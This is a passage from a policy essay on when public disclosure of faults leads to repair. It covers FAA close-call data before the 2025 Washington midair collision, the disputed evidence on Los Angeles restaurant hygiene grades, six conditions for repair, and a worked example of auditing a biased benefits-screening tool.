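Protected reporting can become a form of secrecy. If only officials see the reports and those officials do nothing, nobody else knows there is anything to complain about.

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB's chair as saying the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time. The FAA also had reports of more than 80 serious close calls, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision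 near Washington, D.C* (2026).

According to testimony in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA missed the pattern because it had mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data as part of the probable cause. Protected reporting had existed for half a century, but it had not guaranteed that people would report freely or that anyone would use their reports.

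The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters and keep a public database of where they happen. It also wants a public audit of how the FAA shares its safety data. None of this would expose a pilot who admits a mistake. An airline or a journalist can ask why a helicopter route is still open knowing only the number and location of near misses, without the name an official would need to punish the pilot. Denmark already combines confidential reports with annual public summaries, which include what the authority did in response.

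An AI incident scheme could do the same. The body that receives the reports would keep them confidential, but by a fixed date it would have to publish how many it had received, what kinds of failure they described and what it had done about each kind. The date matters for the same reason that deadlines matter in software security. An outside auditor could read the full reports and check that the summary was fair.

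### The restaurant grades that may not have prevented illness

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are probably the best-known case of disclosure leading to repair. In November 1997 a television programme used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the main evidence that this worked, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. An A came to be worth about 5 percent more revenue than a B, whereas hygiene had previously made no difference to revenue. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent.

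The hospital figures were crucial because inspectors might have become more generous once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers. Fewer sick people would mean that the kitchens really were cleaner. Fung, Graham and Weil made the grades their model of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted similar systems.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the hospital result and then looked at more years of data. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell in Los Angeles, but also in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants:

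| County | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern counties that had escaped the outbreak. The end of the outbreak therefore looked like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues checked this with a placebo test, which applies the same method to places where nothing changed. The estimated improvement in the other southern counties was almost the same as in Los Angeles, although none of them had changed its grading policy.

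Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the statistics. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because cleaner restaurants should not affect them. After the grades began, food-related admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of southern California, while admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent in both. The grades made no difference by those figures. But the 2003 model used a single trend for both kinds of admission in the comparison area, a fall of about 5 percent, which made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional. When Ho and colleagues corrected the model and kept the original comparison with the whole state, a smaller effect remained. It disappeared when they also counted campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had apparently left out.

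Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They pointed out that illness had clearly fallen further in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They found no significant difference from the rest of southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. However, the outbreak is the better explanation, because illness in Orange County began to fall in 1996, two years before the grades, and Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such a spillover.

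The findings on inspection scores and revenue, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine, may well be right. But without the hospital figures, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. Leniency is a serious possibility. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and, according to the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

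A later experiment suggests that customers do respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had carried the warning were less likely to receive another. This is some evidence that restaurants fixed their problems, although the evidence still depends on what inspectors recorded.

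Nobody re-examined the hospital result for nearly 15 years, and by then officials or commentators had cited it in 61 percent of the debates over new grading schemes that Ho and colleagues identified. One way to test any such success is to check whether the same method also finds an improvement where nobody had disclosed anything. The repeat audit of face analysis programs included a rough version of this test when it added Amazon and Kairos.

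### Six conditions for repair

These cases and those from AI suggest six conditions that make repair more likely. The conditions are hypotheses, because the evidence for each comes from different cases and no case meets all six.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discloser can repair the fault | Abandoning a useful system, or covering up the symptom | Moderate: a new target greatly reduced the health risk score's bias, but Amsterdam's correction produced a new one | Some faults need a warning or withdrawal instead |
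| The finding names a remedy or a standard | Endless argument about what to fix | Moderate: Meta met a numerical target, while the two sides in the COMPAS dispute never agreed on one | Owners may fix only what the standard covers |
| The alternative's errors appear beside the system's | Replacing a system with something worse | Weak: people may reject a better model even after a fair comparison | Someone has to audit the staff as well |
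| Silence costs more than candour | Hidden results, and tests that nobody runs | Fairly strong for incident reports, from Denmark | Some careless people escape punishment |
| Someone checks again with new tests | Narrow and cosmetic fixes | Moderate: an outside re-audit found IBM's error rate was far higher than the company had reported | Auditors need money and repeated access |
| Details go first to people who can act | Attacks before a repair is ready | Moderate, mostly from software security | Everyone else waits, and secrets leak |

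The Danish figures are the strongest evidence in the table because reports halved when the authority had to reveal them and multiplied when the law protected them. But the figures concern individuals, who also risk their own lives when they ignore a danger. A company may not bear most of the harm its system causes, so protecting it makes sense only if it also repairs the fault.

Legal protection for disclosure works best when hiding a fault is also risky. Suppose that publishing a bad test result would cost a developer $8 million in lost sales, and that hiding it would cost $20 million if it were discovered. With a one in ten chance of discovery, hiding costs $2 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. The cost of being discovered would have to exceed $80 million to change that. Instead, random inspections could raise the chance of discovery to one in four, and legal protection could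 halve the cost of publishing. Publishing would then be less expensive, at $4 million compared with an average of $5 million for hiding.

Publishing the alternative's errors has the least support, but without them a council can only guess whether caseworkers would do better than its program.

Sending details to people who can act on them is not enough if they have no reason to act, as the collision in Washington showed. Even meeting several of the conditions in the table may not reduce harm. Restaurant grades met several, because owners could clean their kitchens, the grade gave them a standard, and inspectors came back to check. But the evidence that fewer people fell ill is still weak. Designers of AI disclosure schemes should therefore decide at the start how to measure the harm itself, separately from the published score.

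### A city with a biased screening tool

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications for benefits a year, 2,000 of them from recent migrants, and uses a screening tool to choose which applicants to investigate. An audit finds that the tool flags 10 percent of recent migrants for investigations that find nothing wrong, compared with 5 percent of other applicants. The auditors trace much of the gap to the fact that the tool is more likely to flag people with missing entries in their address history, which recent migrants often have for innocent reasons.

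The auditors also had caseworkers screen a random sample of applications without the tool, and reran the tool on old applications with the address history removed. Over a full year, the number of people needlessly investigated would be:

| Method | Migrants | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool as it is | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Caseworkers alone | 180 | 640 | 820 |
| The tool without address history | 120 | 400 | 520 |

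If the city publishes only the gap between 10 and 5 percent, many people will want it to switch the tool off. Switching it off would spare 20 migrants a needless investigation but put 240 other people through one. If the city publishes the whole table, councillors can see that the repair looks better than either alternative. The city should also publish how many real errors each method misses, because a tool that investigated nobody would look perfect in this table.

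The auditors should give the full report to the city, the tool's supplier and the data protection regulator two weeks before anyone else. The city and supplier need time to correct any mistakes in the audit, and giving the regulator a copy makes the report hard to suppress. A longer delay would be hard to justify, because the fault leads to about 80 needless investigations a year and even two weeks affects about three people. In the meantime, a caseworker should review every case that the tool flagged because of address history.

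After two weeks the city should publish the table, the audit's method, the cause of the fault and a date for the repair. Applicants need to know that address history counted against them in order to challenge a decision. They don't need the exact score that triggers an investigation. Publishing that score would mainly help people with something to hide, so the city can share it with only the regulator and vetted researchers. The city should also write to the migrants the tool flagged in the past year and offer to reopen any decision that went against them.

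The city should state in advance what will count as a repair, for example needlessly investigating no more than 6 percent of migrants and 5 percent of everyone else. Three months after the supplier changes the tool, a different auditor should test it on new applications and include groups the first audit left out, such as single parents. Amsterdam's pilot is a good reason not to rely on results from old applications. The city should promise to publish the new result whatever it is. If the tool misses the target, councillors should compare it with up-to-date figures for caseworkers and decide in public whether to keep it.

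The city should act differently if the findings are different. If caseworkers needlessly investigated only 4 percent of each group, or 400 people a year, the city should switch the tool off immediately, because even the repaired version would do worse than the caseworkers. If the supplier refused to explain how the tool worked, the city could not honestly promise a repair. If the auditors also found that outsiders could read applicants' files, they should keep the details of that flaw private until the supplier had fixed it, and publish the rest on time.
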